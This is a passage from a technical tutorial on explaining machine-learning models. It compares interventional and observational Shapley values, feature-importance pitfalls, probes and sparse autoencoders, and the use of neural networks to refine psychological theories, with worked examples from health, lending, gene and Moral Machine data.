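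*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares versions of the Shapley value on the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1). Each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, x₂ and x₃ have correlation r, and x₁ is unrelated to both. In the interventional version, missing inputs average zero whatever else is known, so adding x₂ always raises the expected output by 2. The values are 1, 2 and 3 for every r. In any linear model, an input's interventional value is its coefficient times the difference between the input and its mean.

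In the observational version, learning that x₂ = 1 also raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to r. Leaving out x₁, which always adds 1, the expected outputs are

v(∅) = 0  v({2}) = 2 + 3r  v({3}) = 3 + 2r  v({2,3}) = 5

In half of the orders x₂ comes before x₃ and contributes 2 + 3r. In the other half it comes after x₃ and contributes 5 − (3 + 2r) = 2 − 2r. Averaging these, and doing the same for x₃, gives

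φ₂ = 2 + r/2  φ₃ = 3 − r/2

As r approaches 1, the two inputs come to carry the same information and their values converge on 2.5, even though one coefficient is 50% larger than the other.

The difference is starker if the model is f = x₂ and r = 0.8. The model does not use x₃, but learning x₃ before x₂ raises the expected output by 0.8, and learning it afterwards adds nothing. The observational value of x₃ is the average of the two, 0.4.

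| Model | r | Interventional values of x₂ and x₃ | Observational values of x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ | 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ | 0.99 | 2 and 3 | 2.495 and 2.505 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

### Matching the version to the goal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake to credit an input the model doesn't use, and they recommend the interventional version. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data, and give three demonstrations.

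Chen and colleagues first trained a linear model on US health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, while the observational version gave it some of the other inputs' credit because it is correlated with them. A developer who took the observational result as a description of the model would try to fix a dependence that doesn't exist. But the same behaviour can be useful in a fairness audit, where it can reveal that a model still tracks a sensitive attribute through other inputs after its makers removed the attribute itself. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis can find such proxies too.

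The second demonstration used records from the lending site LendingClub and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change produced by resetting the input. The result still illustrates what a refused applicant needs to know, since some applicants who followed the observational ranking would change things that the lender's model ignores.

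For the third, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 at random as causes, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients, which sets many to zero. At every position in the ranked list, the observational values had recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional values had, and both did better than a random list.

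Debugging a model requires predicting how its output will change if someone alters or removes an input, and interventional values measure that change. If the model relies on a shortcut, observational values would spread the shortcut's credit over every input correlated with it, making it harder to spot. A biologist ranking genes for laboratory experiments, by contrast, has no special interest in this Lasso. If two genes rise and fall together, the Lasso may keep only one, and the other's interventional value is then zero. If the discarded gene was the cause, the biologist will probably never test it. Observational values keep both genes on the list, although some experiments will be wasted.

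The biologist can also change the model instead of the explanation. An Elastic Net adds to the Lasso a penalty on the squared coefficients. If two nearly identical genes need a combined coefficient of 1, the Lasso's penalty is the same for 1 and 0 as for ½ and ½, so chance variation in the data determines the split. The sum of squares is 1 for the first split and ½ for the second, so the Elastic Net spreads the weight across both genes. Interventional values from an Elastic Net recovered about as many genes as observational values from the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the observational values took six hours on a laptop. The Elastic Net is probably the better option when a linear model predicts well, but the demonstration is an easy case because the simulated response was a sum of separate gene effects.

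Papers that report "SHAP values" often don't make clear whether the values are observational or interventional. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally but approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which in effect gives interventional values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of common packages default to the interventional version, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, so anyone who publishes SHAP values should state which version they used.

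### Impossible cases and duplicated inputs

The main complaint about the interventional version is that it queries the model on cases that cannot occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with inputs x₁, x₂ and their product x₃. Replacing x₃ alone produces a case in which x₃ is no longer the product, and training did not determine how the model should respond to such a case. They also cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but not on impossible ones, and so looked fair under a popular SHAP method.

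This can happen without deceit. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) simulated an outcome that had nothing to do with two inputs, x₁ and its near-copy x₂. An accurate linear model still learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which nearly cancels out on unshuffled data. Shuffling x₁ alone stopped the cancellation, and both inputs then appeared relevant under a standard importance score.

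A developer can reply that the model does contain that term, and that it could cause trouble if one of the two sensors failed. That is a good reply for debugging, but a scientist would have drawn a false conclusion about the outcome. One remedy is to treat strongly correlated inputs as a single block and replace them together, which preserves the correlation within the block. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also argues for attributing outputs to groups, because individual scores can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated.

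The observational version avoids impossible cases but has to estimate how all the inputs depend on one another, which is hard with many inputs and little data. Its values also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose the output is the product of two independent inputs, A and B, that average zero, and both equal 1 in this case. The expected output stays at zero until both are known, so each gets ½. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, then A is revealed after B or C in four of the six possible orders and gets ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. The model is the same, but A now looks four times as important as B. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could differ in this way. The analyst should therefore remove or group duplicates before computing the values.

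### Whether Shapley values answer the right question

Kumar and colleagues also object to Shapley values themselves. They argue that the additivity condition suits models that are sums but has no obvious justification for others. If a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, regardless of the inputs' values. With inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each input gets 5. Yet raising the first input by one would double the output to 20, while raising the second by one would increase it only to 11.

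The problem is even clearer in a model with a single input. Let f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so someone with x = 1 has a Shapley value of +2. Any change in x would lower this person's output, but they might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher x would help.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this failure is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the values add up to f(x) minus the average output, and linear, meaning that in a model that is a sum of one-input curves, each input gets what its own curve would give it alone. With one input, completeness settles the value:

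φ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The formula compares two heights and has no term for the slope at x. Changing the curve far from x moves the average, so φ can take any value while the curve near x stays the same. The same construction works with many inputs if the model class is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. A rule could use only the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls as an input increases near x. In the worst case, the sensitivity and specificity of any such rule add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

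Worst cases might be rare, so the researchers also tested ten trained networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. The tasks were to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method, which sums the model's slope along a path from a baseline case, both did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tables, taking the slope at x sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

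The theorem does not apply to linear models, so the loan demonstration still holds. It also does not strictly cover observational values for correlated inputs, because these can violate linearity. In the model f = x₂, linearity would require a value of zero for x₃, but the observational value was 0.4. Observational values are still hardly a safer guide to what the model responds to, since they can credit inputs it does not use. The theorem also does not directly concern rankings that average over many cases to choose candidates for experiments, because people do not use those rankings to predict the effects of small changes to one case.

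For debugging, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the exact question and then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as an input, and a developer wants to know whether changing the input by up to δ can move the output by ε. With n random queries, a simple test raises no false alarms and detects such a dependence with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

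If L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so ten pixels of a watermark would need roughly 20,000. That is still feasible for many models, and a developer who already suspects the watermark should run these queries instead of looking for it in a SHAP heat map.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

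*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, which matters more for discovery. When inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can simultaneously match the model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair, because equally accurate models may rely on different inputs. Using observational values does not help if two correlated inputs have equal causal effects. In the paper's survey of 77 public data sets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

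Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models and report a tie where the average shows no difference. Averaging does for flexible models roughly what the Elastic Net does for linear ones. But the average doesn't describe any single model, so it doesn't help debug an installed one.

### Why neither version identifies causes in the world

The word "interventional" can mislead. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real feature from the number entered into the computer. The interventional version measures how changing the number affects the output. It requires no assumption about what would happen if someone changed the feature itself.

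Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how badly a causal reading can go wrong, even with only two inputs. A doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patients have eaten breakfast. In their simulation,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where carbohydrates are in grams and diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 125 is typical of a healthy patient who has eaten 100 grams of carbohydrates and of a diabetic patient who has eaten none. A good predictor therefore treats a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and the observational values of carbohydrates are negative when the intake is high. The interventional version would not help. The predictor really does lower its output when the recorded carbohydrates go up, and it is right to do so. Neither result means that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

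The gene demonstration avoided this problem because Chen and colleagues had made the genes causes of the simulated response. In real data, a highly ranked gene might be a consequence of the disease, or share a cause with it. Martin and Haufe propose a third version of the Shapley value, which uses a causal diagram to compute what would happen if someone set the other variables by force. This version correctly gives breakfast zero credit, but the researcher must already know the diagram.

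### Choosing the kind of importance for scientific inference

Scientists usually care about a whole population rather than one prediction. They can adapt the Shapley value by defining v(S) as how accurately the inputs in S predict the outcome. Even then, Ewald and colleagues stress that "important" has several meanings and no single score can capture more than one of them. For example, a doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with a disease at all, or whether measuring it adds any information to the biomarkers already measured.

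*MinShap* (2026) gives a simple example in which the answers differ. X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Suppose X₁ has variance 1 and each later step adds independent noise of variance 1. X₃ alone then explains 3 units of the outcome's variance, as much as all three inputs together.

| Question about X₁ | Calculation | Result, in units of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Does it carry any information about the outcome? | Compare a model that uses only X₁ with a constant guess | 1 |
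| Does it add anything to the other inputs? | Retrain without X₁ and compare | 0 |
| What is its share when inputs overlap? | Observational Shapley value | 1/3 |

A hospital deciding which tests to pay for can drop X₁, but a biologist looking for the origin of a disease might be most interested in it. The Shapley value of ⅓ is a compromise that answers neither question, and *MinShap* warns that a ranking by Shapley values can miss the best subset of inputs. *Null importance* (2026) recommends first stating what it would mean scientifically for an input to be irrelevant, then choosing a score that is zero exactly when that holds.

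In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) predicted relapse-free survival for 845 people with colorectal cancer from gene activity, tumour stage, age, sex and tumour site. They measured accuracy by the C-index, the chance that the model correctly ranks which of two patients will relapse sooner, where 0.5 is guessing. The full model scored 0.754. Leaving out the genes lowered this only to 0.731, which might suggest that genes hardly matter.

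But tumour stage carries much of the same information, and genes probably influence the stage. Ordinary observational Shapley values gave the genes 0.130 of the 0.254 by which the model beat guessing, and the stage 0.091. The researchers then used only the orders in which genes come before stage, to reflect the presumed direction of influence. This raised the genes' share to 0.173 and lowered the stage's to 0.062. The genes' contribution is 0.023, 0.130 or 0.173, depending on the question. The highest figure relies on a biological assumption that was not tested with the model, and van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting even that figure causally without further assumptions.

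Each of these figures also needs an error margin, and the right margin depends on what the claim is about. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for these analyses, distinguishes an input's importance to one fitted model, to a training procedure, and to the best possible predictor in the population. Testing one fitted model on new patients gives a margin for that model alone. A claim about the training procedure or the population requires retraining on different samples. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* found that existing packages gave no confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage for observational Shapley importance, and aims to supply them. Testing many inputs also requires correcting for the number of tests, because about 50 of 1,000 irrelevant genes would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

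## Testing for known concepts and searching for unknown ones

Feature attribution is most useful when each input means something by itself, as a patient's age does. A single pixel or word fragment usually doesn't, so for images and text it makes more sense to look for concepts in the network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes.

The choice of method depends on whether anyone can name the concept beforehand. A radiologist who suspects that a network recognises which hospital a scan came from can test for that with a probe or a direct intervention. A political scientist who wants to know what distinguishes two parties' speeches may have no concept to test, and needs a method that proposes some. The answer may be a familiar idea, such as complaints about tax cuts, that is unknown only in the sense that nobody could have specified it in advance.

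### Probing for a known concept

A probe starts with labelled examples. For their benchmark of 500 concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained it. They ran a language model on each text and recorded the activity h at one layer. They then fitted weights w so that

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−h·w))

came close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The language model itself stays the same throughout. On new texts, which included some that used a related word in a different sense, the probes had an average AUC of 0.940.

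The next step is a control test, because the two groups of texts may differ in some simpler way. Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counted words, without using the network's activity. It scored 0.914, so most of the probe's success did not require anything the network had computed. Another useful control varies something irrelevant. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied a data set of human and AI-written texts in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. A probe that reads the activity at the end of the text could score well by detecting punctuation. Giving all the texts the same ending would show whether it does.

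To find out whether the network uses what the probe detects, researchers have to change the activity and watch the output. If w has length 1, they can remove the concept's direction or add more of it:

h′ = h − (h·w)w  or  h′ = h + αw

Wu and colleagues added the direction while the model answered ordinary requests. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 2, giving a high score only to fluent, relevant answers that included the concept. The probes' directions scored 0.098. A simpler direction, the average activity with the concept minus the average without it, detected concepts equally well but scored 0.239.

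A probe that detects a concept well can still work poorly for controlling it, because the probe may give weight to activity that only cancels out noise. The diabetes predictor described earlier used breakfast in the same way, to correct the glucose reading. A failed intervention therefore doesn't rule out that the network uses the concept. The probe may have found the wrong direction, or the same information may be elsewhere in the network. Trying several directions and layers is worthwhile before concluding that a network doesn't use a suspected shortcut.

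### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activity vector x as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)  x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, a constant λ times the sum of the features' sizes, pushes most features to zero, as the Lasso's penalty does with coefficients. Many recent versions instead keep only the K largest features. The idea is that a large collection of texts covers many concepts but each text contains only a few, so a sparse description should tend to give each concept its own feature.

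Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model some texts where the feature is strongly active and others where it is weak or absent, and asking what distinguishes them. To check the name, they ask a language model that has been given only the name to mark where the concept occurs in other texts, then compare its marks with the feature's actual activity. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applied a similar process to images by matching features to a large vocabulary. Glyph has a dictionary of clinical concepts.

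Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, proved why a good name matters. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without something. Let q be the lower of two rates: how often the feature is active when the named concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. If r is the smaller of the shares of texts without the feature and without the concept, then

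S(concept) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − q)/r

Suppose a feature separates popular from unpopular headlines by 0.30, q is 0.85 and r is 0.95. The named concept must then separate them by at least 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. If q is 0.6, the bound falls below zero, so the named concept may not predict popularity even though the feature does.

### Evidence for dividing the work this way

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued for this division in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They observed that the disappointing results came from tasks where the concept was an input to the method, and the encouraging ones from tasks where it was the output. The 2026 conference version has a milder title and acknowledges that sparse autoencoders may also prove useful for known concepts.

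The results on AxBench support the first half of the argument. They are averages over two layers in each of two language models:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering the output (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
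| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing features with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad feature names caused much of the initial failure. But anyone with labelled examples can train a probe, which did slightly better.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data, first from five standard methods and then from a larger set that included classifiers built on sparse autoencoders. The added classifiers won on 14 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding them also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because an autoencoder's reconstruction cannot contain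 more information than the original activity.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal on steering. It matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums. With these labels, steering was about as good as a common form of fine-tuning on several forums, though still worse than prompting. However, the paper kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, which isn't an option for someone who needs to control one particular concept.

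The main evidence on searching for unknown concepts comes from HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues. It trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical summaries of texts, uses a Lasso to select the features that best predict an outcome, and names them. Each name serves as a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. The researchers compared it with BERTopic, which clusters texts into topics; NLParam, which names the units of a network trained to predict the outcome; and HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model for hypotheses directly. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per data set. The researchers then used a language model to mark the concepts in held-out texts and counted how many concepts remained significant in a joint regression after correcting for the number of tests.

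| Method | Headline clicks: significant (AUC) | Restaurant ratings: significant (R²) | Party of speaker: significant (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and no other method produced more than 24. On speeches from the US Congress, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost $70. Counts of 300 phrases from a classic study predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. The language models in the comparison date from 2024, and newer ones can compare many more texts at once, so direct prompting might do better now.

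A statistically significant hypothesis still shows only an association. Readers of the news site Upworthy saw one of two headlines at random, so differences between readers cannot explain why one headline got more clicks. But a headline that mentions surprise may also be shorter or funnier than the other. Testing the effect of mentioning surprise would require pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it. Researchers can also use what they already know to narrow the search. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for variables such as policy area, which helps when a concept is associated with one party in debates about tax and the other in debates about war.

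The division is less clear for debugging. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a standard grammar data set. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong. The researchers had not been looking for this fault, but they also found it by reading the sentences on which an ordinary logistic regression disagreed with the labels. Both methods could also reveal the full stops in the AI-written texts. A developer might therefore start by reading a simple classifier's confident errors. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when there may be several separate problems, since it can split them into different features, or when looking for unsuspected shortcuts in images. The grammar feature was also much more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, probably because it was trained without the faulty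 labels.

### Unstable features and wrong names

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one with 131,000 features, only 30% also appeared under other starting weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2, an old language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones.

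Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activity in every run. The autoencoders divided the same information in different ways, much as equally accurate models can divide credit differently between correlated inputs. A practical remedy is to train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) offers a related method that produces more consistent features and scores nearly the same on the 113 tasks.

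A more serious objection is that features can look meaningful even when training has barely shaped them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared normal sparse autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well the features' names predicted their activity, against 0.90 for the normal ones. When the researchers edited features to change the model's output, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A feature with a convincing name may therefore not be a unit of the network's computation.

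This undermines claims about how a network works much more than hypotheses about texts. As Peng and colleagues note, once a concept has a name, researchers can mark it in the texts directly and discard the feature. An unreliable feature then wastes a test but doesn't produce a false finding, though it can still cause missed findings. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of them, almost all common, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, especially in medicine, where the important sign may be rare.

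A feature's name can also be wrong or too narrow. In the experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature seemed to represent living rooms. It scored 0.99 on English text, but 0.64 on French because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

### What a refutable claim must specify

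Checking an explanation on new texts helps only if the explanation rules something out, and some are too vague to do that. For example, one of HypoGeniC's hypotheses was that a headline does well if it "uses strong emotional language or evokes curiosity". Readers could say this of almost any popular headline, and two people marking the same headlines might often disagree about which ones fit.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives an example of a claim that sounds precise but is still ambiguous. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with a masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the training texts every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would be harmless. No further text of the same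 kind can settle it. The claim that the neuron causes a biased translation becomes refutable when it specifies the following (the thresholds are illustrative):

| What to specify | In the translation example |
|---|---|
| The component, and how to find it again | A direction at a stated layer, which reappears in at least nine of ten training runs |
| When it should be active and when it shouldn't, and in what kind of text | Active for doctors of either sex, inactive for men who aren't doctors, in both news and fiction |
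| What altering it should change, and by how much | Removing it lowers the share of masculine translations of "the doctor" by at least 20 percentage points |
| What should stay the same | Translations of "the man" change by less than 2 points |
| What would count as failure | Missing any of these thresholds, or doing no better than a random direction |

The second row matters because a feature's role can change with the type of text. The paper cites a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. The fourth row guards against interventions that work only by damaging the model in general. A claim about headlines or speeches doesn't need the rows on components and interventions, but it still needs a concept that different readers mark the same way, a predicted direction and size of effect, and texts that weren't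 used to find it.

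## Finding what a psychological theory misses

Psychologists who study choices usually have a theory already, and want to know where it goes wrong. The obvious way to find out is to list the cases in which the theory's predictions are furthest from what people did. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, argue that in a very large data set many of those cases are noise. They propose comparing the theory with an accurate network instead, in a procedure they call scientific regret minimization:

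1. Train a network on the data with no psychological theory built in.
2. Fit a readable theory to the same data.
3. For each case, subtract the theory's prediction from the network's.
4. Look at the cases with the largest differences, name what they have in common, and add it to the theory.
5. Refit the theory, and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.
6. Test the named patterns in new experiments.

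A residual is the difference between a theory's prediction and either the data or another model's prediction. Researchers compare a simpler theory against the network, which is accurate but opaque and serves as the reference model. "Regret" means errors the theory could have avoided. The procedure uses only the network's predictions, so it needs none of the attribution or concept methods described above.

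Ordinary model comparison is little help with this much data. The Akaike information criterion, for example, scores a model by

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters, L is the probability that the model gives to the data, and lower scores are better. With 15 million decisions, an extra parameter pays for itself if it raises the average log probability of a decision by one ten-millionth. The criterion therefore nearly always favours the bigger model, and it cannot suggest a variable that nobody has thought of.

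### When the network is the better guide

Let f(x) be the average response that a huge group of people would give to case x, g(x) the theory's prediction and f̂(x) the network's. The recorded response is y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and has variance σ². As in the earlier formula for the noise ceiling, the expected squared gap between theory and data is true error plus noise:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

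For the gap between theory and network, write f̂ − g as (f − g) + (f̂ − f) and square it:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

Both results begin with the theory's true error, which is what the psychologist wants to see. The other terms are contamination, and the comparison with the network has less of it when

2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²] < σ²

If the network's errors are unrelated to the theory's, the first term is zero. The network is then the better guide if its mean squared error is below the noise variance.

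The noise variance depends on how many people faced each case. If about half of 100 people choose an option, the observed proportion has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 2,541 people, the standard error is only 1 point. A network that is typically 3 points off would be more accurate than the data when fewer than about 280 people faced a case, so it makes sense to use the network for those cases and the data for the rest.

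Noise is a bigger problem when picking out the largest residuals than the averages suggest. With 10,000 cases and 100 people per case, chance alone would push the most extreme proportion about 20 percentage points from its true value. Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the general point by drawing noisy data from a known curve and fitting a straight line to it as the "theory". Once there was enough data for a network's error to fall below the noise, the differences between the line and the network's predictions matched the line's true errors better than the differences between the line and the data did.

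Nobody knows f outside a simulation, so the researchers instead treated the network as ready once it predicted better than the theory. This rule is lenient, because a network can predict better than a poor theory and still be less accurate than well-sampled data. The inequality can also hold when the network shares the theory's errors. If those errors were identical, the left side would be negative and the condition would hold for any amount of noise, but every residual would be zero. A small gap between theory and network is therefore weak evidence that the theory is right.

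### The Moral Machine study

The Moral Machine is a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot avoid killing someone. Agrawal and colleagues used 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups, drawn from twenty kinds of character such as girls, doctors, criminals and dogs.

Their starting theory gives each side a value:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

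Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side and uᵢ is the worth of each. The second sum covers moral principles, with fₘ equal to 1 if principle m applies and λₘ as its strength. At first there were two principles, a penalty if saving the side meant swerving and a penalty if its members were crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left side is

P(left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

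This theory has 22 parameters, while the network has over 3,000. The network did worse than the theory on small samples of the data and better on large ones.

In the first round, the theory's predictions differed most from the network's when a human was crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally. In one such dilemma, the theory predicted that 70% of people would kill the human. The network predicted 27%, and 30% of the 2,541 participants did. The theory was wrong because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the extra value it gave a human over an animal. The researchers added a principle that humans come before animals, whatever the circumstances. Another cluster of gaps suggested a principle favouring the young over the old.

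These were two of six contrasts that the Moral Machine's makers had built into the dilemmas, and Agrawal and colleagues added all six. Some of the first round's improvement therefore came from knowing the experiment's design. The network was not essential in this round either. In the dilemma with 2,541 people, the theory was about 40 points off whether it was compared with the data or with the network's prediction. The network itself was 3 points from the data, three times the sampling error. The later rounds are better evidence for the method because their patterns were subtler.

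| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting theory | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| With the six contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts, such as criminals against animals | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations of contrasts, signals and the car's path | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Looking up how people answered each dilemma | 0.804 | 0.890 |

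The theory now matches the network's performance, but that does not make the theory complete. The lookup score in the last row is an optimistic estimate of the noise ceiling, because it uses the same answers that it predicts, but the network may still have missed something, and the procedure cannot find anything the network missed.

An automatic search did worse. It started with 1,562 features, including all two-way and three-way interactions, and kept 181, but its accuracy was only 0.758. Whether a dilemma pits humans against animals depends on everyone on both sides, so an interaction of two or three characters cannot express it, though a person who looked at the dilemmas could see it at once.

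The final theory is readable in that each weight has a name, but it has just over 200 weights, and they overlap. For example, the weights for a dog and a man are nearly equal, at 0.333 and 0.339, while a separate term for humans against animals, with a weight of 1.034, accounts for most of the difference in how people value them. Someone who wanted a short theory of moral judgment might reasonably stop after the first or second round.

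### A dilemma with suspect data

The theory's largest disagreement with the data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 people who faced this dilemma, 99.4% chose to kill the humans. The theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues then found 44 similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans.

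Sampling error cannot explain the odd result, which they describe as noisy. If the true figure were 25.5%, the standard error with 649 people would be 1.7 points, and the recorded figure would be 43 standard errors away. A coding mistake or many repeated answers from one source could produce it, though the cause is unknown. The equations above do not cover such faults, because they assume that errors in the data average zero.

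Here the trusted model helped debug the data. This dilemma would have topped a list of the theory's disagreements with the data in all four rounds. In the second round, the next dilemma on the list was one where none of 1,124 people killed the left-hand group, although the network predicted that 44% would. But a network that smooths over bad data will also smooth over a real exception. The 44 similar dilemmas are much stronger evidence against the record than the network's prediction is, and putting the same dilemma to a few hundred new people would show whether the record is wrong.

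### Testing the patterns on new people

Agrawal and colleagues chose three patterns from the later rounds, registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For two of the patterns, they also predicted where there would be no effect.

| Pattern | Predicted effects that were significant | Predicted absences with no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| People protect criminals less than other humans against dogs | 18 of 18 | – |
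| People penalise children for crossing illegally more when an adult is with them | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| With no crossing signal, people treat a lower-valued person in the car's path almost like someone crossing illegally | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

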